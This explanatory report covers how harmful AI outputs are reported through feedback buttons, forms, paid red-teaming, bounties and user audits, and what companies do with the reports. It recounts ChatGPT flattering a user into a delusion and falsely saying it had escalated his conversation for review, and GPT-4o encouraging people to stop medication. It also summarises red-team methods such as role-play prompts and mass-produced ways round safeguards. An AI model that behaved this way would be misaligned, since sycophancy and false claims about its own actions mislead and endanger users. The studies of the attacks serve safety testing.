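# How Users and Paid Workers Report Harmful AI Behaviour, and What Companies Do With the Reports

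## How a harmful output becomes a report

Companies test AI systems before release, but the tests miss some harmful behaviour. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a product team that spent many months working on gender and racial bias in its image-captioning software, then learned after release that the software was calling mosques and synagogues "churches". Users, or people the company pays to test the product, are often the first to see such a fault. A user report is a message in which someone who used an AI system, or was affected by it, says that it did something harmful.

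In May 2025, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, that the fate of the world depended on him. When he realised this was false, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know immediately. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review, which it could not do. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff, who explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. Most of the steps between the harm and the company's answer are on record because Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reviewed the full transcript with Brooks's permission for *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

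### The chain from output to fix

Someone notices a harmful output and reports it. The company then sorts the report, checks it, changes something and replies. A report can fail at any of these steps, and Brooks's had problems at nearly all of them.

*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes a user who took about three weeks to notice his delusion and got free of it with help from a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini. The fault in his case was sycophancy, an AI system's habit of flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of truth or their interests, which is hard to spot for a person under its influence. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70% of 1,503 people surveyed in the United States in May 2025 said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. However,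 recognising an error in a confident answer is much harder than knowing that errors happen.

Once a person notices a harmful output, they have to find a channel for reporting it and believe that the channel is meant for this sort of complaint. Brooks tried to report through the chatbot itself before he tried the support address.

Companies sort incoming reports through triage, in which staff or software rank them by urgency, credibility and type, and send each to whoever can deal with it. Brooks asked for "immediate escalation to your Trust & Safety or legal team". Support replied with a general message about chatbots making things up and advice to give bad answers a thumbs-down. Adler has some sympathy for the company, which receives an enormous volume of questions and employs many support staff who are not equipped to handle a user in crisis. Specialists also struggle with volume. Pulitzer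 Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* is about a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages.

To check a report, staff read the conversation or try to make the system produce the same output again. This can be difficult because a chatbot may answer the same question differently the second time, and some faults develop only over a long exchange. Brooks's conversation ran to more than a million words. He offered the full transcripts and later sent files of excerpts, but saw no sign that anyone with the power to change things had read them.

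The changes a company can make depend on the fault. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) names two remedies for harmful outputs from its chatbot, Claude. Engineers can adjust the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. They can also update the reward models, which score answers during training to steer the model towards some kinds of answer and away from others. A company can also withdraw a bad version and restore the previous one.

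The last step is a reply to the user, which may never come. In September 2025 researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used OpenAI's web form to report 20 harmful ChatGPT answers about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Within two weeks they had received one reply, which did not specify the report it was about, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test measured only replies, so OpenAI may have acted on some of the reports without telling the sender, though a user who hears nothing has little reason to report again.

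### The channels

Reports reach a company, or the public, by six main routes.

- The feedback button is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down control beside an AI answer, sometimes followed by a short form. In ChatGPT, OpenAI explains, a user taps the thumbs-down, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern".
- Report forms and safety email addresses take longer messages. Anthropic keeps an inbox for "erroneous, biased, or even offensive responses", and in Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* the company asks people who email about safety issues for enough detail to replicate them.
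- A public post goes to everyone at once, and the company may or may not see it. Other users can try the same thing and post what they get, so a good part of the checking happens before the company is involved.
- In paid testing the company recruits the people who look for faults. Some do red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system misbehave; others work as raters, whom the company pays to judge outputs, for instance as harmful or harmless.
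- A bounty is a cash reward for a fault that meets published rules. OpenAI (2026) opened one for safety problems in March 2026. One kind of entry is an attack in which text from an outsider hijacks a user's AI agent, and it has to work at least half the time.
- Incident databases, usually public, collect cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Most entries are news events, as Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out, which makes them a poor place to learn how one chatbot behaves from day to day.

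These routes suit different harms, and none suited Brooks's complaint very well. It was too long to submit through a feedback button, and a bounty hunter could have submitted it only under a clause that lets OpenAI consider, case by case, flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a discrete remedy.

The feedback button is the reporting route that most users see. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined 40 products with generative AI features and found that 8 had no feedback mechanism. When the thumbs led to a list of complaints, the list always covered quality, such as relevance and tone, but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content. The researchers also asked 13 eBay users to report imaginary problems through a prototype. Some of those with a serious harm to report skipped the thumbs at first and searched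 the menus for a more serious option, especially if they thought the thumbs were only for voting. We can't tell how common this is from 13 customers of one shopping site, but the confusion is understandable, because the thumbs are both a vote and a way to complain, and companies use the votes to train their models.

That double use contributed to a fault in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users publicly posted examples of the new version encouraging people to stop taking their medication and endorsing conspiracy theories. These posts brought the fault to the company's attention. About a week later, Dai and colleagues recount, OpenAI withdrew the update. Frik and colleagues note that the company later named several causes of the sycophancy, including a training signal that drew partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

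### Harmful behaviour and misuse

Brooks wasn't trying to do anything wrong. The harm came from what ChatGPT told him, so any remedy lay in changing ChatGPT. In cases of misuse, by contrast, a person tries to get the system's help with something harmful, such as writing malware or planning an attack, and the company can respond by warning that person or closing the account. Many conversations involve both misuse and harmful behaviour by the system. If someone asks for help with an attack and the chatbot gives it, the user has broken the rules and the system has also failed.

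Companies often run both kinds of case through one queue, mostly for practical reasons. The evidence in both is a transcript, and nobody knows whether the prompt or the answer is at fault until someone has read it. The same people often handle both. Anthropic says its Safeguards team writes the usage policy, tests for harmful outputs, works with the training teams and acts against accounts. Both kinds also pass through classifiers, programs that sort text or images into categories such as harmful and harmless. Both may also arrive through the same form. OpenAI uses one web form for reports about ChatGPT's answers, shared conversations and forum posts, and sends people in the European Union to the same form to report content under the Digital Services Act.

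Staff who have learned to look for one kind of problem can miss others in a shared queue. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence by users. Automated systems flag a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context and decides whether the user has broken the rules, whether the case needs a closer look, or whether to dismiss it as low-risk. This seems a sensible way to catch dangerous users. But a reviewer who applied it to Brooks's conversation would have found that the user had broken no rule, which is a reason to dismiss the case.

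Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect that ChatGPT was over-validating Brooks, but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

### An invented example: 10,000 harmful outputs

Some arithmetic helps to show where reports go missing. The figures here are invented. Suppose that a chatbot produces 10,000 harmful outputs in a month, that users notice 40% of them, that they report 2% of the ones they notice, and that half of the reports contain enough detail to check. Users then notice 4,000 outputs and report 80, and the company has 40 reports that it can check:

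10,000 × 0.40 × 0.02 × 0.50 = 40

More outputs are lost at noticing than at any other step, with 6,000 going unnoticed, but reporting has by far the highest rate of loss, since 98 of every 100 noticed outputs are never reported.

| Step | Invented rate | Left after this step | Checkable reports if this rate doubles | Checkable reports if this rate reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the output | 40% | 4,000 | 80 | 100 |
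| That person reports it | 2% | 80 | 80 | 2,000 |
| The report has enough detail | 50% | 40 | 80 | 80 |

Because the rates multiply, doubling any one of them gives 80 checkable reports. But the reporting rate has the most room to grow. If people noticed every harmful output, the total would rise to only 100, and if every report had enough detail to check, it would rise to 80. If everyone who noticed a harmful output reported it, there would be 2,000 checkable reports.

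The work for staff also differs. If the rate of noticing or reporting doubles, staff receive 160 reports and can't check half of them. If the share with enough detail doubles, they still receive 80 reports and can check them all. Changing one rate may also change the others. An easier button might double the reporting rate but attract hastier reports. If the share with enough detail then fell to a quarter, staff would have 160 reports to sort and could still check only 40.

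Rare faults are the most likely to leave no checkable report. At these rates, one harmful output in 250 leads to a checkable report, so a fault that occurred 100 times in the month would have about a two-in-three chance of producing none, assuming each occurrence is independent. A fault that affected every user, as the April 2025 update seems to have done, would produce checkable reports.

### Four views on whom to rely on

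People disagree about which part of this chain to trust. Some would rely on ordinary users, who are numerous and use these systems in situations that no tester would think to set up. Others prefer paid and recruited testers, who look for faults on purpose and can record what they did well enough for an engineer to repeat it. Supporters of automated monitoring want classifiers and language models to read the conversations, so that nobody needs to notice a problem or complain. Others want reports to go to a body outside the company, arguing that a company has reasons not to act on an awkward report.

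Much of the disagreement is about four questions of fact. Do people notice harm and report it? Can a company trust what users and raters call harmful, given that they often disagree with one another? How many similar reports are enough to count as evidence of a fault in the system, rather than chance or a coordinated campaign? And do companies act on good evidence?

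## The case for relying on ordinary users

A test team can look only for faults that someone on the team has thought of. A computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" when the message was addressed to people from certain countries, including Lebanon. To find that fault on purpose, a tester would have to know Persian and think of trying condolences with different countries. Anyone who read both languages and was translating such a message would see the error straight away. Other users then tried their own sentences and found the same error for some other countries.

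Millions of people with different languages, jobs and families use a popular system, and together they try things that no test plan includes. This is the argument for relying on users, and it doesn't require the average user to be a better tester than a professional.

More testing before release would probably not close this gap. Shen and colleagues, who collected the Google Translate case, point out that some faults arise only when people use a system in ways its makers did not foresee. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its exchanges with Twitter users, was producing racist and misogynistic posts within 24 hours. Testers may also lack the background to recognise a harm. Hiring outside workers is of limited help, because they do set tasks away from their normal use of technology and may not resemble the product's users.

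### How scattered users reach a shared finding

In an algorithm audit, experts usually query a system many times and study its outputs for signs of harm. Shen and colleagues use the term "everyday algorithm auditing" when ordinary users detect and investigate harmful behaviour while using a system. They gathered 15 cases and examined four closely. Such an audit can go through four steps: a user comes across a fault, the user tells others, people propose and test explanations, and someone fixes the fault. Many audits stop early or take the steps out of order.

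The best-known case went through all four. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, tweeted screenshots of a video call in which the software had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. Twitter used an algorithm to choose which part of a wide picture to show in the preview, and the preview showed only Madland, who is white. When Madland swapped the two sides of the picture, the preview still showed only him.

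Strangers then improved on the test. One made a long image with Mitch McConnell, a white US senator, at one end and Barack Obama at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that the algorithm might prefer McConnell's red tie to Obama's blue one, so the tester swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, and a few tried cartoon characters and dogs. An engineering lead at Twitter explained that the algorithm did not use facial recognition. Twitter had tested the feature for bias before using it. The company apologised, and in May 2021 removed the algorithm.

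The tie test is a reasonable experiment because it changes only one thing and rules out a rival explanation. But nobody counted the tests that showed no bias, and users whose pictures came out fairly had less reason to post them. Some faults can be shown without such a count. When Google Photos labelled a photo of Black people "gorillas", one example was enough, because the software should never do that. Showing that an algorithm favours one group over another takes many comparisons, though, and most users have no training in statistics. In the Twitter case, users' findings prompted experts to take the measurements afterwards.

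Shen and colleagues began with prominent cases they already knew and searched news and social media for more. Their collection is good evidence that users can find faults that companies miss. It doesn't show what share of faults users find, because it would not include faults that nobody noticed, or that one person noticed and nobody discussed.

### Where users look

DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, studied how people search for harmful algorithmic behaviour when asked to. They had 23 people search Google Images and think aloud in interviews of about an hour each. The participants then kept a diary of such behaviour for 14 days, and some of them discussed the group's findings in four workshops.

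In the interviews, the researchers assigned some searches that they expected to return biased results, such as "thug", which returned mostly pictures of Black men. Participants usually noticed the expected bias and often noticed other biases too. For example, many noticed that disabled people were missing from the wedding pictures, which the researchers had not anticipated.

In the diaries, 22 people submitted 160 reports. They came across 74 of the cases in ordinary use and found the other 86 by looking for them. The researchers paid $5 a report for up to six reports, but participants submitted just over seven on average.

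Participants' own experiences shaped what they looked for. A participant who described herself as plus-size noticed the lack of larger bodies in pictures of a "group of people". Another searched for "maid" after thinking of *The Help*, a film about Black domestic workers. This supports the argument about coverage but also limits it, because a group of users will tend to miss harms outside its members' experience. People who volunteer to look for bias may also be unrepresentative of users in general. Nobody who volunteered for the study described themselves as "very conservative", and half as many men as women took part, although the researchers invited every man who filled in the form.

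Many of the 160 reports would have been hard to act on. Although 84 gave some sign that an algorithm was responsible and 126 explained why the behaviour was harmful, only 77 did both. The researchers had encouraged participants to send in doubtful cases, so these figures probably understate what users can do. Still, ten participants said they found it difficult to know whether a bias was really there, and they disagreed about whether the results for "beautiful woman" were racially diverse.

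One workshop group discussed a report that YouTube kept recommending game-design videos aimed at men. They wanted to know the user's age and gender, whether personalised advertising was on, whether the browser was in private mode, and what the user had searched for before. The user could have answered all of these questions if the report form had included them.

### Tools that extend a user's judgement

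Someone who suspects a pattern may need thousands of labelled examples to show it, and few people have time to label that many. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool called IndieLabel that reduces this work. The user labels a small number of outputs, and a model predicts how that user would label the rest.

The tool uses collaborative filtering, a method many film and music services use to make recommendations. It works only if the training data of the system being audited includes individual raters' judgements, not just their average. Suppose a user labels 20 online comments and marks one containing a reclaimed slur as harmless. If past raters who labelled those 20 comments similarly also marked hundreds of other comments containing the slur as harmless, the tool predicts that this user would too. It then shows the user the topics on which these predictions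 differ most from the system's own scores. The user looks through the likely errors and writes a report.

Lam and colleagues tried IndieLabel on Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity. Publishers such as *The New York Times* and *El País* use it to flag or reject readers' comments. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, says the team picked Perspective partly because technical experts had already audited it, so the users' findings could be compared with theirs. The 17 participants, none of them technical, found problems that the experts had found. They also raised some that had received less attention. Perspective was too lenient with veiled hate that perpetuates stigma, and it too often flagged slurs that the groups they target had reclaimed.

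This is fairly good evidence of what lay people can add, because the expert audits give a baseline that the Twitter case lacked.

The sample is small, though, and most of the labels are predictions. A user who doesn't check them could report a pattern that the tool only predicted. An outsider also can't use the method unless the company shares its raters' individual judgements.

AVID's *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* describes user-driven discovery of harm as "far too rare". It names expertise as a major barrier, since users often lack the skills, time and resources to investigate systematically.

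These early studies mostly concerned search engines, image tools and comment filters. WeAudit, which Deng and colleagues presented in 2025, applies the same idea to generative AI. Shen and colleagues saw that users in all their cases had no good way to keep track of one another's findings and build on them. WeAudit addresses this problem. It leads users through six activities, from exploring to verifying, and 45 users tried it over three weeks. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) credits WeAudit with letting users audit together and report harms in a form that AI practitioners can act on. A three-week study with recruited users can't show whether people would keep auditing unprompted.

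### Harms that depend on the conversation

The argument about coverage also applies to chatbots that adapt to their users. Most audits test a model that has no memory of earlier exchanges. A personalised chatbot draws on what a person has said before, so it may behave towards that person in ways no tester has seen. Cha argues that some harms therefore show up only in real interaction.

Cha adds that people in the same demographic group can reasonably react differently to the same answer, and that one person's view can change. Someone may at first enjoy food recommendations that reflect their culture and later find them reductive. If so, no outside team could list in advance everything that would count as harm.

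This is a position paper with no new data, but Allan Brooks's case fits the first part of the argument well, since his delusion grew over one very long conversation. It follows that somebody has to look at real conversations, but not that the user has to report them, because a classifier could read the same conversations.

Cha argues that harm depends on how a person experiences an output, which a system can only guess at. But Cha limits the argument to "experiential harms", which make users feel bad and which they can identify for themselves. Brooks was slow to notice the harm to him. The argument is much stronger for stereotyping or condescension than for flattery, which people may enjoy.

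Personalisation also makes it harder for users to check one another's findings. The Twitter tests worked because anyone could upload a picture and see what the algorithm did with it. When a chatbot's answer depends on the user's history, a stranger who types the same prompt may get a different answer, which proves little either way. Cha would let users mark a harmful moment during the conversation, explain it if they wish, and see how others have described similar harms. Users could then adopt, change or reject those descriptions. This would keep some of the benefit of working together without requiring everyone to reproduce the same output.

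### Systems that people cannot try out

Some of the people most affected by AI never use it. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) gives housing assessment, child welfare prediction and predictive policing as examples. The people affected by these systems cannot test them and may not know they exist.

One response is to describe a system to members of the public and ask what could go wrong. Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues did this in *Beyond Bias Detection* (2026), with 110 participants and 13 public-sector systems. They recruited people online, showed them a short video on AI bias, and excluded anyone who got either of two questions about it wrong. For each of up to three systems, participants read how it worked, rated the risk of a mistake from 1 to 5, and said which groups it might harm.

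Participants' risk ratings broadly matched the severity scores that the research team had assigned. They gave immigration fraud detection an average of 4.33 and a system for optimising renewable energy 3.20. But differences between systems accounted for only about 11% of the variation in scores, while differences between participants accounted for roughly three times as much. Jackson and colleagues call this "principled subjectivity", meaning that people apply steady personal values while adjusting to the case. Participants were also better at recognising bias than at turning what they recognised into design priorities.

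The study gives some reason to trust how ordinary people think about risk. It gives less reason to rely on users to find faults, because participants judged written descriptions and never saw a system produce an output.

### What spreads, and who does the work

The main objection to relying on users is that they find problems that are vivid and easy to share. Shen and colleagues' own cases give this objection considerable support. In January 2019, more than a year before Madland's tweet, a user pointed out that Twitter's cropping algorithm had cut two women's heads out of a picture but kept two men's. Hardly anyone joined in, although the people who started the two audits had similarly large followings and the same algorithm was at fault. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Black Lives Matter movement may have made people more alert to racial bias in 2020, or that the racial tests were easier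 to copy and adapt, but they leave the question open.

Attention was a poor guide to the strength of the evidence in several other cases too:

| Case | What users noticed | Attention | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter cropping, race | Previews favoured lighter-skinned faces | Thousands of users and wide press coverage | Twitter apologised and removed the algorithm |
| Twitter cropping, gender | A preview cut off women's heads and kept men's | A handful of users | No change at the time |
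| Yelp | Good reviews seemed to vanish after businesses declined to buy advertising | Nearly 700 lawsuits and heavy publicity | The lawsuits failed and nobody proved the bias |
| Booking.com | The lowest possible marks still gave a hotel 2.5 out of 10 | Little publicity | The company later lowered the minimum to 1 |
| Portrait AI | An app redrew people of colour as white | Very few news articles | The app's description carried an apology, but the fault remained when Li and colleagues wrote |
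| Apple Card | Husbands reported much higher credit limits than their wives | Celebrities and heavy press coverage | A New York regulator investigated and found no illegal discrimination |

The Yelp and Apple Card complaints attracted a great deal of interest, although users could not see how either algorithm reached its decisions. There was little interest in the Booking.com fault, which anyone could confirm by filling in the site's form.

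To study who does what in these audits, Li and colleagues collected 17,984 tweets about four cases: Twitter's racial cropping, Portrait AI, Apple Card, and ImageNet Roulette, an art project that exposed offensive labels in a well-known image dataset. They sorted 1,800 tweets by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest. In the Twitter case, 69% of the tweets were emotional reactions, about 10% offered evidence and 6% proposed an explanation. In the Apple Card case, 85% passed on news or drew other people in, and under 4% offered evidence. Portrait AI had the highest share of evidence, at 72.5%, and was not fixed. Many of those tweets came from people who were just sharing their portraits, so its share is only roughly comparable with the others.

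Very few people did sustained work. The typical participant in each case posted once, and in the Twitter case only 6% of the 10,160 people posted more than once. The accounts that posted most often were mostly not the ones whose posts spread furthest. The ten accounts that spread the Apple Card story furthest all had more than 1,000 followers.

Li and colleagues defend people who post once in anger because, in large numbers, they draw in journalists and regulators. Three of the four cases led to some kind of intervention. This is a fair point about getting a company's attention, but if fixes depend on outrage, a small group with no well-known members may wait a long time for a harm that affects them to be fixed.

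Some users also have to do more of this work than others. Cha argues that people poorly served by a chatbot's defaults will get more harmful answers and have more to correct. They may also have to reveal more about themselves to explain what was wrong, with no assurance that anything will change. Paying users is an obvious remedy, but Shen and colleagues warn that rewards could weaken users' existing motives. Participants in the diary study kept reporting after the payments stopped, which is slightly reassuring.

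Organised collection can deal with part of the objection. In 2020 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, released RegretsReporter, a browser extension that let people report YouTube videos they regretted watching. The reports went to Mozilla's researchers, so a report could count even if nobody would have shared it. By May 2021 volunteers had sent 3,362 reports from 91 countries. YouTube's recommendations had led people to 71% of the videos. The rate of regrets was 60% higher in countries where English is not a primary language, a difference that no single viewer could have seen.

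RegretsReporter still depended on who chose to take part. Some 37,380 people volunteered, and at least nine in ten of them never sent a report, even though they had installed a tool for that purpose. It did reduce the work for each volunteer, who could report a video in a few clicks and leave the analysis to Mozilla.

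## The case for paid and recruited testers

Most people who installed RegretsReporter never sent a report, which is a normal risk with volunteers. A company that pays testers can decide which harms they look for, how many conversations they have and what they write down afterwards, and it can do this before the product reaches the public.

Paid testing should also produce better records. Many of the diary reports that DeVos and colleagues collected lacked details an engineer would need. A paid tester works in the company's own software, which saves the whole conversation, so an engineer doesn't have to ask what the tester typed.

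On this view, paid testers only have to look where the company asks them to, even if they are no better than users at spotting harm. This doesn't cover harms that the company didn't think of.

### How a paid task runs

Anthropic published its procedure for an early exercise of this kind, in which 324 people in the United States attacked the company's experimental chatbots 38,961 times (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*).

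Anthropic recruited 307 workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for a fee, and 17 through Upwork, a site for freelancers. It warned them that they might see upsetting material, asked them to "make the AI behave badly" and gave a few example topics. Workers chose their own topics, so they could avoid subjects they found too distressing. Before each attempt, they wrote a short description of their plan.

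The worker then talked to the chatbot, usually for one to four turns. At each turn the software showed two possible answers and the worker picked the more harmful one. Showing two answers doubled the chances of catching a bad one, and each choice became training data. At the end, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. Mechanical Turk workers received between $7.50 and $9.50 for a task of five conversations. They could finish at least two tasks an hour, so they earned at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time. Upwork freelancers received $20 an hour.

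Three freelancers later read each of 1,000 transcripts, scored the attack again on the same scale and tagged the type of harm. They often disagreed with one another and with the original attacker. Agreement among the four was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 means raters always agree and 0 means they agree no more often than chance would produce.

### What the company learned

Anthropic's engineers used the workers' choices between pairs of answers to train a second model to score how harmless an answer was. Some chatbots wrote 16 answers and showed only those scored least harmful. Workers found these chatbots the hardest to attack, although the chatbots tended to stay safe by dodging the question. The engineers trained other chatbots to produce high-scoring answers, and larger versions of these were harder to attack.

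A simpler safety measure was to first give the chatbot examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The crowdworkers found such chatbots about as easy to attack as those with no safety measure, although earlier tests with a fixed list of prompts had suggested that the examples made a chatbot less toxic. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts may have been less hostile than a person in conversation. This is a strong argument for paying testers, because a company that relied on the fixed list would have thought its chatbot safer than it was.

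The study is weaker evidence that paid testers cover a planned range of harms. About 50 workers made about 80% of the attacks, an average of some 600 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. Some workers were also much better at attacking than others. The workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. Paying by the task rewarded speed, and some workers wrote one request for an insult and reused it with different groups of people and different first letters.

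The workers also left gaps in what they tried. Nobody tried to get harmful computer code, although the models had learned from code. Anthropic's own staff found they could get offensive answers by asking a chatbot to play an unpleasant character, a type of attack missing from the workers' data. When workers asked for instructions for making drugs or weapons, Anthropic didn't know whether the workers had the expertise to judge the answers. Some of these gaps arose because Anthropic had kept the instructions open to encourage creativity.

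Companies can recruit testers to fill particular gaps. Mercor, a firm that supplies contractors to AI developers, has advertised for German speakers to write and classify prompts that test how models handle sensitive topics. The pay was $48 to $52 an hour, according to AITraining.jobs' *Bilingual German Generalist Expert*.

AI tools can help testers think of things to try. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 people test a shopping chatbot with and without such help. Without it, an average of 4.0% of their attacks succeeded. This rose to 14.2% when AI agents suggested prompts, pointed out likely failures and drafted the reports. The suggestions broadened what each person tried but also steered their later attempts. Testers often accepted the agents' assessments and drafts with little change. A company that provides these tools therefore finds more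 failures per tester, but perhaps gets less of the human judgement it is paying for.

Park and colleagues also asked four people who work on responsible AI what they would need before acting on the results. Beyond a summary of failures, they wanted to know which areas the testers had covered, how each finding had come about and whether the same attack still worked after a fix. A saved transcript contains only some of this information.

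### Public events

Some organisations recruit testers from the public, for a few days or through an open competition. The best-known event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tried to make eight language models misbehave. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the developers. The organisers set 21 topics, including cybersecurity, misinformation and human rights.

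OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the organisers' summary, in which the most successful methods looked much like ordinary use. Participants asked for a story, or spoke with authority on a subject until the model agreed with something false. The organisers concluded that users could do the same by accident, because people naturally tell a chatbot their preferences and personal details. If so, an attack at a conference can reveal a fault that also affects ordinary users.

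The event produced more than 17,000 conversations, or fewer than eight per person. That total includes conversations that didn't lead to a confirmed fault. The published data don't identify which company's model gave which answer. Some companies entered research models with little safety training, while others entered systems with extra layers of protection. The results are therefore more useful for studying language models in general than for fixing a particular product.

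*Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) describes another open competition, in which participants looked for prompts that seemed safe but led image generators to produce unsafe pictures. Users might trigger such faults by accident. Participants submitted prompts about everyday things such as fruit punch, jam and red paint, which a filter that checks only the words of a prompt could easily miss. The organisers opened the contest to everyone partly because small private teams often rely on automated methods, which miss subtle harms.

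### Paying by result

A company pays a bounty only for a successful finding, so it can invite thousands of people without employing them. In 2021 Twitter invited the public to look for bias in its picture-cropping algorithm through what it called an "algorithmic bias bounty".

The 2024 DEF CON event shows how hard it can be to decide which reports deserve payment. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-day bounty for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers deliberately overstated the model's abilities in its documentation. To win money, participants had to show that a problem was important, supported by evidence and contrary to the documentation. The 495 participants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 in total.

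Most reports failed at the first stage of review. The most common reason was that the participant had shown only one example of a known weakness. Every language model gives some bad answers, so one bad answer can't show that a model fails more often than its documentation states. In response, the judges introduced a $50 prize for an interesting single prompt and a $500 prize for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then found that they could mass-produce ways around the model's safeguards and earn $50 for each. After the first day, the judges stopped paying the smaller prize for these.

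One security engineer was frustrated by the early rejections and later by the rule changes. But after several discussions with the judges, he learned to collect evidence of systematic failures, and he earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the small early payments. His case suggests that a bounty can teach people to write better reports, although teaching him took a lot of the judges' time.

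The event also avoided a weakness of the Twitter audit, in which nobody counted the tests that showed no bias. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't submit only the failures. When the judges checked these records, they found several reports whose arguments didn't match the data. They also found that the organisers had connected OLMo to its safety filter more permissively than expected, which made the model easier to attack.

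Most participants tried to get round the safeguards, as one might expect at a hacking conference. Far fewer looked for harm to people who ask ordinary questions. Two days was also too short to reproduce Allan Brooks's delusion, which lasted three weeks. OpenAI's 2026 bounty similarly favours faults that people can repeat on demand, because it sets a minimum success rate for hijacks.

### Reading real conversations

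Paid workers can also read what ordinary users have already asked. OpenAI employs hundreds of contractors to do this under the name Project Lily, as *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) revealed. The contractors choose a task from a dashboard and read a real prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation. They then summarise what the user wanted, and rate and criticise a set of ChatGPT's answers. Among other things, OpenAI wants them to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and to stop it presenting itself as human.

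Having contractors review users' real conversations with ChatGPT combines some advantages of users and paid testers. The test team doesn't have to invent the conversations, and the contractor reading them is not the person ChatGPT is flattering. Contractors sometimes also see a summary of the user's past activity, which should help them judge answers that depend on it. But their job is to compare answers, and their ratings may improve a later version without helping the person in the conversation.

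Having contractors read real conversations also reduces users' privacy. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI runs a filter to remove personal information but acknowledges that the filter makes mistakes. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote private. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that OpenAI did not answer when Cox asked where it had told users about the human readers. OpenAI pointed to a help page after the story came out. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review, but only for users who switch on a setting.

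Project Lily is part of a much larger operation. OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document described in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Some of them check the others' work, and several contractors have lost their jobs for using AI in their work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes underemployed writers, professionals facing layoffs and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

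### Pay and working conditions

An early group of about three dozen workers in Kenya helped OpenAI build the filter that keeps toxic text out of ChatGPT. From November 2021, they labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for Sama, an outsourcing company that OpenAI was paying $12.50 an hour. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) found from payslips and other internal documents that the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour.

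All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions of a scene he had read. The workers described counselling as rare and unhelpful because of the pressure to be productive. Three recalled having to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift.

Sama disputed much of this. It said the requirement was 70 passages, workers could earn $1.46 to $3.74 an hour, and they could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material. In 2023 Richard Mathenge, another of the workers, told TIME that they had been "dealing with serious trauma". That July he and three former colleagues asked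 Kenya's Parliament to investigate the outsourcing of such work.

By contrast, Ganguli and colleagues' workers mostly reported enjoying the task and having few negative feelings. Those who attacked the chatbots chose their own subjects, and those who reviewed transcripts could preview the harmful text and skip it. The well-being survey was optional, so people who disliked the work may not have answered. Still, the difference gives some reason to think that workload and the freedom to refuse affect how much psychological harm the work causes.

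Better pay doesn't guarantee better working conditions. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces an investigation by Varsha Bansal, who spoke to ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies people to rate Google's chatbot, Gemini, and its AI search summaries. Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer, took a job there as a "writing analyst" and ended up moderating violent and sexual material full time. She said that nobody had warned her, and that the ten-minute limit on each task contributed to anxiety and panic attacks.

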